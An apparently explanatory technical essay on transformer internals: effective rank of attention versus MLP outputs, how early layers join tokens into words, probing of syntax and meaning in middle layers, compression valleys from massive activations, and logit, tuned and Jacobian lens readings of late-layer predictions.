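One advantage of the PCA maps over a classifier is that PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't choose axes to separate blue from red. The colours still separate along the first two axes, so the difference between them, whatever its cause, is among the largest in the data.

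### How many directions each output uses

One can also compare the shapes of the two clouds directly, without a map. A common measure is effective rank, which section 2 described as roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. To compute it, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix, subtract their average, and find the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Each singular value is proportional to the spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

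```
p_k            = σ_k / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ... )
effective rank = exp( − sum over k of  p_k · ln p_k )
```

The effective rank is 1 for vectors that vary along a single line and 4 for vectors that spread equally along four directions. If vectors vary along two directions, with three times as much spread in one as in the other, the effective rank is about 1.75.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured effective rank using 10 million vectors for each kind of activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, the effective rank is about 60% of that width for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They subtracted the average first, so a constant offset can't produce this difference. Attention outputs vary mostly within a smaller set of directions than MLP outputs do.

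They also checked whether the unused directions matter to the model. They kept only the directions of greatest spread in a middle block's outputs and measured how much of the loss this recovered, compared with removing the outputs entirely. Recovering over 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention and 95.3% for the MLP.

This matters for the LLaMA maps because Ning and colleagues kept only 512 of the 4,096 dimensions. If LLaMA-7B resembles Llama 3.1 8B, this reduction removed more of the variation in the MLP outputs than in the attention outputs. It can't have created the separation by itself, since the GPT-2 vectors separate without it, but the shape of the red region in the LLaMA maps is less trustworthy than the shape of the blue one.

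The gap between attention and MLP outputs holds across models, although the exact percentages vary. The table gives the effective rank in a middle layer as a percentage of the stream's width, calculated from the counts that Wang and colleagues report.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
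| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

In every row, attention outputs have between two thirds and about three quarters of the effective rank of MLP outputs. The residual stream's effective rank is much less consistent. In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, it is lower than that of either output. The summary "attention 60%, everything else 90%" therefore fairly describes Llama 3.1 8B, but not transformers in general.

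Much of the cause is in attention's output matrix, W_O, which compresses the heads' combined results into fewer directions. The ICML 2026 version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes this to overlap between heads. Two heads that can each write to two directions of a four-dimensional stream can together fill all four, but only three if they share a direction. With 32 heads, many such overlaps are possible.

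These measurements also cover layers that the colour maps leave out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of attention outputs rises slowly, from 57% of the width in block 7 to 61% in block 15 and 65% in block 23. The effective rank of MLP outputs stays high for most of the model but is also low in the last two blocks. The contrast between low-rank attention outputs and high-rank MLP outputs therefore weakens at the end of the model, which a colour map of blocks 6 to 27 would not show.

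The narrowness affects comparisons between depths that use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into separate features. Many of the features are "dead", meaning that they never activate, and Wang and colleagues found far more dead features for attention outputs than for the residual stream. With 16,384 features and their strictest limit on how many could be active at once, 85% of the features for attention in block 7 were dead, compared with 58% in block 23. The larger number of live features in block 23 could mean that later attention represents more things, but it could just as well come from the way training an autoencoder interacts with a narrow cloud, since starting the features off inside the directions that attention uses removed most of the dead ones. The trend with depth is also inconsistent, since block 23 had more dead features than block 15 under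 the loosest limit.

### What the outputs do to the stream's spread

An output can have a low effective rank itself and still raise the effective rank of the stream. Two findings that appear to conflict therefore need not. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* reports that attention raises the stream's effective rank at the bottleneck (the layer where the stream is most compressed), while the MLP lowers it (section 2).

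A small example shows how both can be true. Four tokens enter a block with the stream vectors (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), which vary widely in the first coordinate and slightly in the second. Attention then doubles each token's second coordinate. The MLP adds half of the first coordinate and subtracts half of the second.

| Vectors | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Effective rank |
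|---|---|---|---|
| Stream on entry | ±4 | ±1 | 1.25 |
| Attention output | 0 | ±1 | 1.00 |
| Stream after attention | ±4 | ±2 | 1.65 |
| MLP output | ±2 | ±1, opposite in sign to the stream | 1.65 |
| Stream after the MLP | ±6 | ±1 | 1.13 |

The attention output varies along a single line, but it raises the stream's effective rank because it strengthens the direction in which the stream varied little. The MLP output has a higher effective rank than the attention output, but it lowers the stream's effective rank because it strengthens the dominant direction and weakens the other.

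The table uses the effective rank formula from *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, which replaces the singular values with the variances (the squares of the spreads). Squaring gives the largest direction more weight. Two directions with spreads of 3 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.75 under Wang and colleagues' formula and 1.38 under this one. The two papers' results can't be compared directly, because they use different formulas and measure different sets of vectors. Wang and colleagues pool millions of tokens from many texts, while *How Language Models Compress and Compare* compares the tokens within a single prompt.

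In Pythia-410M, the bottleneck develops during training. Effective rank is nearly flat across depth at initialization, then a dip appears in the middle layers and deepens. The opposite effects of attention and the MLP have not been checked against untrained weights.

The bottleneck can also come early. In Qwen2.5-7B it lies at a relative depth of about 0.11 (around block 3 of 28), whereas the model's preference for the correct answer is clearest at about 0.74. The opposite effects of attention and the MLP at the bottleneck therefore describe an early layer in this model, and they give no reason to expect the same opposition near the end. Block 3 is also where the MLPs start to add massive activations, and a single vector with a very large norm can lower the effective rank of a whole prompt's activations. Some of the MLP's compression there may therefore come from the first token alone. Rerunning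 the analysis without that token would test this.

The finding that attention expands and the MLP compresses applies to one measure at one depth. In its main experiments, which use multiple-choice prompts, the same study also measures how strongly the tokens of different options vary together, relative to the tokens within one option. The signs are reversed for this ratio, which attention lowers by 4.0% on average and the MLP raises by 2.5%.

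Experiments on toy models suggest that the roles can move. For an undergraduate thesis, *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, Kang (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks. Attention was largely enough for looking up the value that belongs to a key, while modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock) relied on both attention and MLPs. On modular addition, the later layers compressed the residual stream much more than the earlier ones during grokking, when a model that memorized its training examples long before starts to solve new ones. When Kang froze the weights of layer 0 so that it could not learn to compress, the model still learned to solve new examples, and the compression moved to later layers.

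## What early and middle layers build

To learn what a model has computed by a given depth, researchers check which tokens attention draws on, test what a probe can read from the residual stream, and patch activations to see which ones affect the model's output. These methods examine the content of a component's output, whereas lengths, maps and ranks describe only its shape. Broadly, early layers join tokens into words, and middle layers compute what those words mean in context. The evidence for the early layers' role is fairly strong, but findings about the middle layers depend a lot on the model and the measurement.

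### Four stages with fuzzy boundaries

This picture matches the first two of the four stages that Lad and colleagues propose (section 2). The table gives the full account.

| Stage | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favors nearby tokens; deleting the first layer ruins the output |
| 2. Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes improve, with little progress toward the next token |
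| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| 4. Residual sharpening | Clears away leftovers and narrows the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens appear; MLP outputs grow |

The stages are a hypothesis. One layer may do work from several stages, and a particular token may not follow the average path. Part of the evidence is that the layers fall into blocks, with similar representations within each block. Nearby layers would be similar anyway because each layer adds to a running sum, but that is no reason to expect distinct blocks. The blocks are therefore somewhat better evidence for stages than a gradual drift would be.

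### Attention to nearby tokens

A model needs attention to combine the pieces of a word, so Lad and colleagues measured the share of each token's attention that goes to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, averaged over all the heads in a layer. Attention is strongly concentrated on nearby tokens in early layers and becomes less local with depth.

The decline is a little hard to interpret because attention weights have to sum to one. Suppose a head gives half its weight to nearby tokens and half to distant ones. If it then puts 80% of its weight on the first token as an attention sink and still splits the rest evenly, the nearby share falls from 50% to 10% without any shift toward distant text. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights would show how much of the decline comes from sinks.

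Some early heads combine the tokens of a single word. Lad and colleagues compared 16-token inputs that end in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate", with inputs that don't. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 moves information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. The last token attends most strongly to the word's first token, a pattern that is absent in the other inputs. They call this a "subjoiner" head and consider such heads one of several ways models combine local context.

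Attention patterns depend on the texts a researcher happens to choose. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided this by working from the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running the model at all. They used the 12-block version. Leaving out the normalization, the score that a head gives to token j when it computes the output at token i is

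```
score(i,j) = (e_i + p_i) · W · (e_j + p_j)  +  b · (e_j + p_j)
```

Here e is a token's embedding, p is the vector for its position, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from a bias. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term e_i · W · e_j depends only on which tokens are at positions i and j, so one can compute it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

For the token "iens", the two highest-scoring partners for head 7, out of 50,257, are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". To check this more broadly, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with the word pairs in a large collection of web text. Roughly speaking, if we draw one token that comes before the current token in that text and another at random, head 7 scores the first one higher about 88% of the time. Head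 1 does so only 40% of the time, because it gives its highest scores to copies of the current token.

The terms that depend only on position favor nearby tokens. Together, the two preferences direct attention to nearby tokens that belong together, as detokenization requires. But the weights show only where a head attends, not what the model does with the information. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that single-token words don't need joining, and leave open how the model would switch the process off for those words.

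### What the first MLP receives

Head 7 in GPT-2's first layer draws on earlier tokens, which makes it a counterexample to a claim by Lad and colleagues. They describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding and write that it is "only a function of the current token". That is true of the first MLP in a model with parallel blocks, such as Pythia, because attention and the MLP receive the same input (section 1).

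In block 0 of Pythia, the MLP's input is just the token's embedding, so the MLP adds the same vector every time a given token appears. A lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry could replace it. The block's output still depends on earlier tokens because attention adds its own output. In a sequential model, even the first MLP receives information from earlier tokens, although it may not use it much.

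The difference matters for neurons that respond to sequences of tokens. Kamoda and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found early MLP neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split in two, and others that respond to compound words. A simple version of such a neuron adds 1 if the current token is "tarian", adds 1 if attention has brought in "Liber" from the previous token, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the total is negative. With only one of the two pieces, the total is −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero. With both, it outputs 0.5. No neuron in Pythia's first MLP can work like this, because that MLP does not receive the first attention layer's output.

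### Testing how the pieces are joined

Patching can show whether attention and MLPs divide the work in this way. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them in two, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They counted a split as successful if the residual stream at the last piece had a high cosine similarity to the stream for the whole word at layer 30 of 32.

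This cosine seems to track the model's behavior. The model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest cosines, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

They then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece. For each pair, they patched outputs at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed.

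| Successful and failed split | Piece that differs | Patching attention in layer 1 | Patching the MLP in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po‑or", "err‑or" | First | 53% | Under 28% |
| "fo‑lder", "fo‑od" | Last | 1% | 53% |

Patching attention has an effect only when the first piece differs, so attention in layer 1 evidently carries information about that piece. Busigin and Pinter found a much smaller effect for ordinary context. The same kind of patch closed only 6.2% of the gap between phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words. Patching anything before layer 1 had no effect. Llama 2 is a sequential model, so its first MLP could in principle use earlier tokens, but it seems to do little to join the pieces of a word.

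Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The evidence for the MLP's part is somewhat weaker. When the last pieces differ, the patched MLP output may carry information about the new last piece without combining it with anything. Removing the MLP output in layer 1 lowers the cosine from 0.95 to 0.78, so the MLP clearly contributes. But the cosine stays fairly high without it, and removing the MLP output in layer 0 has a similar effect.

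Three heads together account for 39 of attention's 53 percentage points, but their outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding. Attention therefore moves the representation only slightly toward the whole word.

Longer words take a few more layers to assemble. The last piece of a two-piece word holds most of the information needed to recover the word (80% of the gap) after layer 2, and the last piece of a six-piece word does after layer 6. The middle pieces help by passing information along. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole word.

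Across twelve models, the number of layers needed depended on how the model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, which applies position information inside attention, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models that add a learned position vector to each embedding needed 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary encoding makes it easier for a head to find the previous token, but they haven't tested this.

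All these words were single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Rare words and names are always split into several tokens, so they have no single-token version to compare with, and the model may process them differently. This gap matters because names are very important when a model recalls facts.

### Word meaning in the middle layers

"Bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, so joining the tokens "ban" and "k" doesn't settle the word's meaning. The word-in-context task tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to do this task from the word's activations. In models of several families and sizes, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

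The task suits a comparison across depth because the word starts with the same embedding in both sentences, so a probe on the embeddings can do little better than chance. Any improvement must come from context that attention brings in. The fall after the middle is harder to interpret, because the model may discard the distinction or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The layer where probe accuracy peaks also doesn't show which component computed the information, since a probe at layer 15 can detect something that the MLP in layer 6 added. Probing each component's output separately narrows this down, but the component may only be copying information that was already in the residual stream.

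### Does syntax come before semantics?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT's layers for several kinds of linguistic information. It reported a sequence that resembles the steps of traditional language software: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which words refer to the same thing. The common summary that early layers handle syntax and later ones semantics comes from this paper. However, the paper found this order only in aggregate, and within individual sentences, later layers often changed an early result.

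Later work only partly supports this order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but with information spread over more layers than the peaks suggest. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the original evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and concluded that the separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They argue that layers alone are too coarse to explain how BERT organizes language.

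*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers, includes 56 probing studies that report which layers syntax is easiest to read from. These are most often the middle layers, where Lad and colleagues also found word meaning. The studies usually describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers rather than confined to them, and they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review.

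The best recent evidence suggests that semantic information does appear later than syntactic information, but that syntactic information is still present in the later layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They compared sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also compared sentences with their paraphrases. Their similarity score is 0 if two sets of representations are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbors match perfectly.

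When the token vectors were kept in order, sentences with shared syntax scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and their scores dropped clearly only at the last layer. This may be because most words have a usual part of speech, which the embedding can already record, whereas a model has to combine words before two differently phrased sentences look alike.

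Acevedo and colleagues also removed the direction shared by sentences with the same meaning, and syntactic similarity barely changed. Removing the direction shared by sentences with the same syntax weakened semantic similarity by more than that. Syntactic and semantic information are therefore partly separate, but they don't occupy separate sets of layers.

### Relations and analogies

A finer test keeps the type of information the same but makes it more complex. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama models very short texts and probed the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at each layer. Some probes tested for a property of one object, such as whether an apple is edible. Others tested for a relation between two things, such as whether a church and an organ are related.

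The hardest probing task was distinguishing valid analogies from invalid ones. For example, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid, but swapping the last two nouns makes it invalid. Both halves still contain a related pair after the swap, so detecting the difference requires comparing the halves. The table adds relative depths to Bogdan's layer numbers.

| Model | What the probe reads | Best layers | Relative depth |
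|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | One object | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| | Relation between two objects | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| | Analogy | 10–15 | 36–54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | Relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 15–20% |
| | Relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 31–41% |

The small model fits the idea of a steady progression from simple to complex, although the step from relations to analogies is slight. The large model does not, because its probes improve with depth, then get clearly worse, then improve again. This pattern is most visible in the attention and MLP outputs. The second peak is at about the same relative depth as the small model's relation peak, so the early peak is the one the small model lacks. The double peak also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5.

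As a possible explanation, Bogdan speculates that the model may process a phrase locally at first and return to it after gathering wider context. In texts where about 100 words of filler followed the objects, probes on the last filler word could still detect whether the objects were related, but they worked best in deeper layers than before. In the large model, the stream carried this older information most strongly around layer 35, close to the second peak. The evidence comes from small sets of examples, including 60 word pairs and 50 analogies.

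The filler result also complicates the idea that deeper layers represent more abstract information. Whether a church and an organ are related is a simple fact about two words, and it was easiest to read from late layers only because the words were far back in the text. Some of what looks like abstraction in late layers may instead reflect how far back the relevant words are.

In the second half of the large model, attention outputs alternate from one layer to the next between carrying a lot of this information and carrying little. The layers that carry a lot are largely the same across experiments. Sampling only every fifth layer could easily make this zigzag look like a trend.

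### Readable is not the same as used

All of these results come from probes, and a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream records whether a word is a noun, and every later component ignores that coordinate. A probe would identify nouns perfectly, even though setting the coordinate to zero would not change the model's output.

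*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that a high probe score can also mean that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself, rather than that the representation is rich. One check is to shuffle the labels. Busigin and Pinter found a direction in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B that predicts whether the model will join a split word successfully. It ranks a success above a failure 94% of the time, but only about 50% with shuffled labels. The drop shows that the probe can't fit arbitrary labels this well, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

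To test whether a model uses information, one has to remove it and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with BERT. Probes could read parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information hurt word prediction most at layer 11, near the end. The usual order would suggest that parts of speech matter most in the early layers.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that how well probes could extract syntax from a model did not predict how well the model did on tests of English syntax. A peak in probe accuracy at the middle layers is therefore good evidence of where information is easy to read, but much weaker evidence of where the model relies on it. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene on the model.

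### Mixing, compression and one huge vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of the middle layers, based on massive activations. It divides a model into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the model's depth, attention is diffuse and mixes information from many tokens. From 20% to 85%, the first token's vector is enormous, most heads attend to that token, and the representations are "compressed". In the last 15%, the vectors return to similar lengths and attention becomes sharp again.

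Compression here means that the singular values are very unequal. The reason is simple. Stack the stream vectors of all the tokens as the rows of a matrix, with the first token's vector x₀ on top. The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the most that the rows' squared lengths along any single direction can add up to. The direction of x₀ is one of the candidates, so

```
σ₁²  ≥  |x₀|²  +  sum over i ≥ 1 of |x_i|² · cos² θ_i
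```

where θ_i is the angle between x_i and x₀. If x₀ is long enough, σ₁² has to be nearly as large as all the squared singular values put together.

For example, a text might have 100 tokens whose stream vectors are all perpendicular, the first with length 1,000 and the other 99 with length 10. The squared lengths are 1,000,000 for the first token and 9,900 for the rest combined, so one direction holds 99% of the total. The effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is about 1.1. Without the first token, it is 99. A "compression valley" this deep can therefore appear even when the ordinary tokens have not been compressed.

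Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the measure of spread stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the huge vector in several steps, and preventing the drop in spread completely requires blocking all of them.

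They also suggest that compression helps the model keep high-level content and drop the rest, and note that probes on several tasks do best at 25–75% of depth. This suggestion is less convincing, because the valley comes mostly from one token with little meaning, so it is weak evidence of how the model represents the others. Probing a model without the massive activations would be a more direct test.

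Other results also make it doubtful that the valley is necessary. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest activation in Pythia-410M was 17,536, compared with 378 in a version with gated attention. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, describe research that estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which representations vary locally, and found a peak in the middle layers where the compression account has a valley. The estimate relies on distances between close neighbors, so one distant vector barely affects it. The two findings are compatible, but whether the middle layers appear to compress depends heavily on the measure.

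The "diffuse" early attention in this account can be consistent with the local attention that Lad and colleagues found. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure diffuseness by the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when a token attends equally to everything before it. If a token can attend to 1,000 tokens, gives half its attention to the nearest five and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is still 72% of the maximum, even though each nearby token gets about 200 times as much weight as a distant one. Averaging over heads could also hide a mixture of local and diffuse heads.

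The claim that mixing halts in the middle layers is harder to accept as stated. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama-like models can also mix strongly in these layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, other tokens contribute most in layers 9 to 18, not at the start.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating attention weights as contributions. A token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector (section 1). The first token's value vector is usually very short, so a head that puts most of its weight there may still add mostly information from other tokens. A few such heads could bring together the words needed for a relation or an analogy, even in layers where mixing seems to have stopped, judging by the average attention pattern.

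## How late layers turn representations into predictions

The middle layers may hold the meaning of "bank", but a language model still has to turn that representation into a prediction of the next token. Researchers study this step mainly with the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. These predictions start to approach the final one only around the middle of the model, partly because the final prediction forms late and partly because of the lens itself.

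### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post. With h for the residual stream after some layer, Norm for the model's final normalization and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the formula is

```
lens(h) = softmax( W_U · Norm(h) )
```

Suppose a model has a residual stream with two coordinates and a vocabulary of three tokens, and Norm scales every vector to length 1. The unembedding rows are (10, 0) for "the", (0, 10) for "Paris" and (0, 5) for "London". A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized state. For the text "The capital of France is", the early state is (8, 6), and later layers add (−2, 2).

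| State | Logits for "the", "Paris", "London" | "the" | "Paris" | "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: (8, 6) | 8, 6, 3 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Late: (6, 8) | 6, 8, 4 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% |

Two numbers usually summarize a reading. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the reading is from the model's final output, and is zero only if the two are identical:

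```
entropy        = − sum of  p_lens · ln p_lens
KL divergence  =   sum of  p_final · ln( p_final / p_lens )
```

In the example, entropy barely changes (0.40 early, 0.44 late), but the early reading has a KL divergence of 1.5 from the late one, so a low-entropy reading can still be far from the final prediction.

Some descriptions of the logit lens, such as the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leave Norm out of the formula. That would distort comparisons between layers, because the residual stream vector h gets longer with depth. Without Norm, doubling h doubles every logit and concentrates the probability on the top token, so entropy would fall with depth even if h never changed direction.

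### When the final prediction appears

Lad and colleagues found that the entropy of the readings stays high through the early and middle layers, then falls steadily from about the midpoint. They contradict themselves on the KL divergence, first calling it low throughout the early and middle layers, then saying it declines steadily from around the middle. "Low" is almost certainly a slip for "high". A low divergence would mean that the early layers already give nearly the final prediction, but in the same passage they describe those layers as far from a confident prediction.

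Csordás and colleagues found the same timing in Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times as large as any in that study. They also counted how many of the lens's top five tokens are among the model's final top five. Around the middle of the model, the KL divergence starts to drop and the overlap starts to rise sharply. At the same depth, the components' relative contributions fall and their cosines with the stream turn positive (section 2).

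The cosines and contributions don't depend on the lens, so their agreement with the lens results is useful evidence. But both lens studies rely on the same assumption, which could make early layers look less informative than they are.

### Unreadable does not mean empty

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a token with the same direction as the final layer. Suppose that in the toy model's early layers the first coordinate stands for "Paris", and a later layer swaps the two coordinates. The early state (10, 0) then determines that the model will answer "Paris", but the logit lens gives "the" a probability of over 99%.

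The tuned lens is one reply to this problem. It adds a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer, as Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, set out:

```
tuned lens(h) = softmax( W_U · Norm(A·h + b) )
```

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final output. In the example, training would make A swap the coordinates. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the resulting intermediate predictions as better calibrated, meaning their probabilities more closely match how often they are correct.

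Training also creates a new problem, because it rewards the tuned lens for matching the model's final output by any means. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, A has almost 17 million entries, so the lens may compute part of the answer itself, several layers before the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step.

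The Jacobian lens uses a matrix J for each layer. J measures how a small change in the stream at that layer affects the final stream at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens applies the usual readout to J·h, where h is the stream at that layer. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the model's output.

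Zahedi and colleagues compared the logit and Jacobian lenses in Gemma-3-4B, on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the state typically enters the Jacobian lens's top five at layer 7, but doesn't enter the logit lens's top five until layer 22 of 34. When they used directions from the Jacobian lens to replace one state with another at layer 21, such as "Texas" with "California", the model gave the new state's capital for 92% of the pairs they tried. The model could therefore use the state before the logit lens would typically show it.

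The two lenses also each assign every word a direction in the stream. The cosine between the two directions for the same word averages 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, and reaches 0.79 only at layer 33. The coding in this model therefore seems to approach that of the output late. Yet when Zahedi and colleagues added a word's output direction to the last token's stream at layers 6 to 8, the model predicted that word at least 90% of the time. An early layer could apparently write a prediction in the output's coding, so the difference in coding doesn't fully explain the lack of readable predictions there. However, the added vector was as long as the stream itself, far longer than what a component would normally add.

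The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians across contexts, which can hide a feature's effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the average need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. If a feature raises the logit of "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the rest, its average effect is zero.

Attempts to replicate the Anthropic work have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at nearly every layer of two small GPT-2 models. This failure is weak evidence because the test used only 60 prompts and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

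Next-token predictions appear late even when the layers are read with the Jacobian lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's top tokens almost never include the model's actual next token in the early layers. They include it slightly more often in the middle layers and much more often in roughly the last 8% of the depth. In the first third, the lens's readings are mostly noise. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there.

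### Early guesses are mostly common tokens

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find which tokens the early layers rank highest. They gave four models passages from Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and grouped each layer's top prediction by how common the token is. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only about 33% of the time at the final layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early predictions of common tokens, and nearly all of the early predictions of rarer tokens.

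In the "guess-then-refine" account, early layers predict common tokens because these are the best guesses when there is little context. Later layers replace these guesses as more information becomes available.

The result may reflect the tuned lens as much as the model. If an early state contained no information about the text, the lens could do no better than give the average of the model's final predictions every time. If "the" had a probability of 6% in that average and every other token had less, "the" would be the top guess at every position. A large share of top guesses can therefore be common tokens even if the model doesn't strongly favor them. Gupta and colleagues tested variants of the tuned lens, however, and maintain that the readings reflect information in the early layers.

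The logit lens also favors common tokens. In the GPT-2 replication, the constant term in the final readout correlated with log token frequency at about 0.66. Removing that term worsened the median rank of the model's next token at the first layer from 43 to 910, so most of the apparent early success came from the readout rather than the hidden state.

The same caution applies to the finding that function words and punctuation become predictable earlier than nouns and verbs, because a lens that always outputs "the" is right from the first layer whenever the answer is "the".

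The evidence from multiple-choice questions is stronger because it includes an intervention. In the first half of the model, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rise to the top ranks of the tuned lens's predictions. The model settles on one of them in the later layers. To check this in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues took the state at the answer position from a question about sentiment and patched it into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The change came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

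### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

Which components produce the late change? Lad and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that act directly on the vocabulary. Each neuron has an output vector w, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying w by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on every token's logit. They classified neurons by the shape of this list of effects, using two statistics. With e for an effect, μ for the mean effect and s for the standard deviation,

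```
skew      =  average of  ((e − μ) / s)³
kurtosis  =  average of  ((e − μ) / s)⁴
```

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have effects far larger than the rest. Skew shows whether those large effects are mostly positive or negative. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. For a vocabulary of ten tokens, the statistics work out as follows:

| Effect on the ten logits | Skew | Kurtosis | Type of neuron |
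|---|---|---|---|
| +10 for one token, 0 for the others | 2.7 | 8.1 | Prediction |
| −10 for one token, 0 for the others | −2.7 | 8.1 | Suppression |
| +1 for five tokens, −1 for five | 0 | 1 | Neither |

Across 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common roughly 85% of the way through. They become rarer in about the last 10% of layers, where suppression neurons increase sharply and outnumber them. MLP outputs are also longest there (section 2). The distribution of these neurons is part of the evidence for the last two of the four stages Lad and colleagues propose (section 4).

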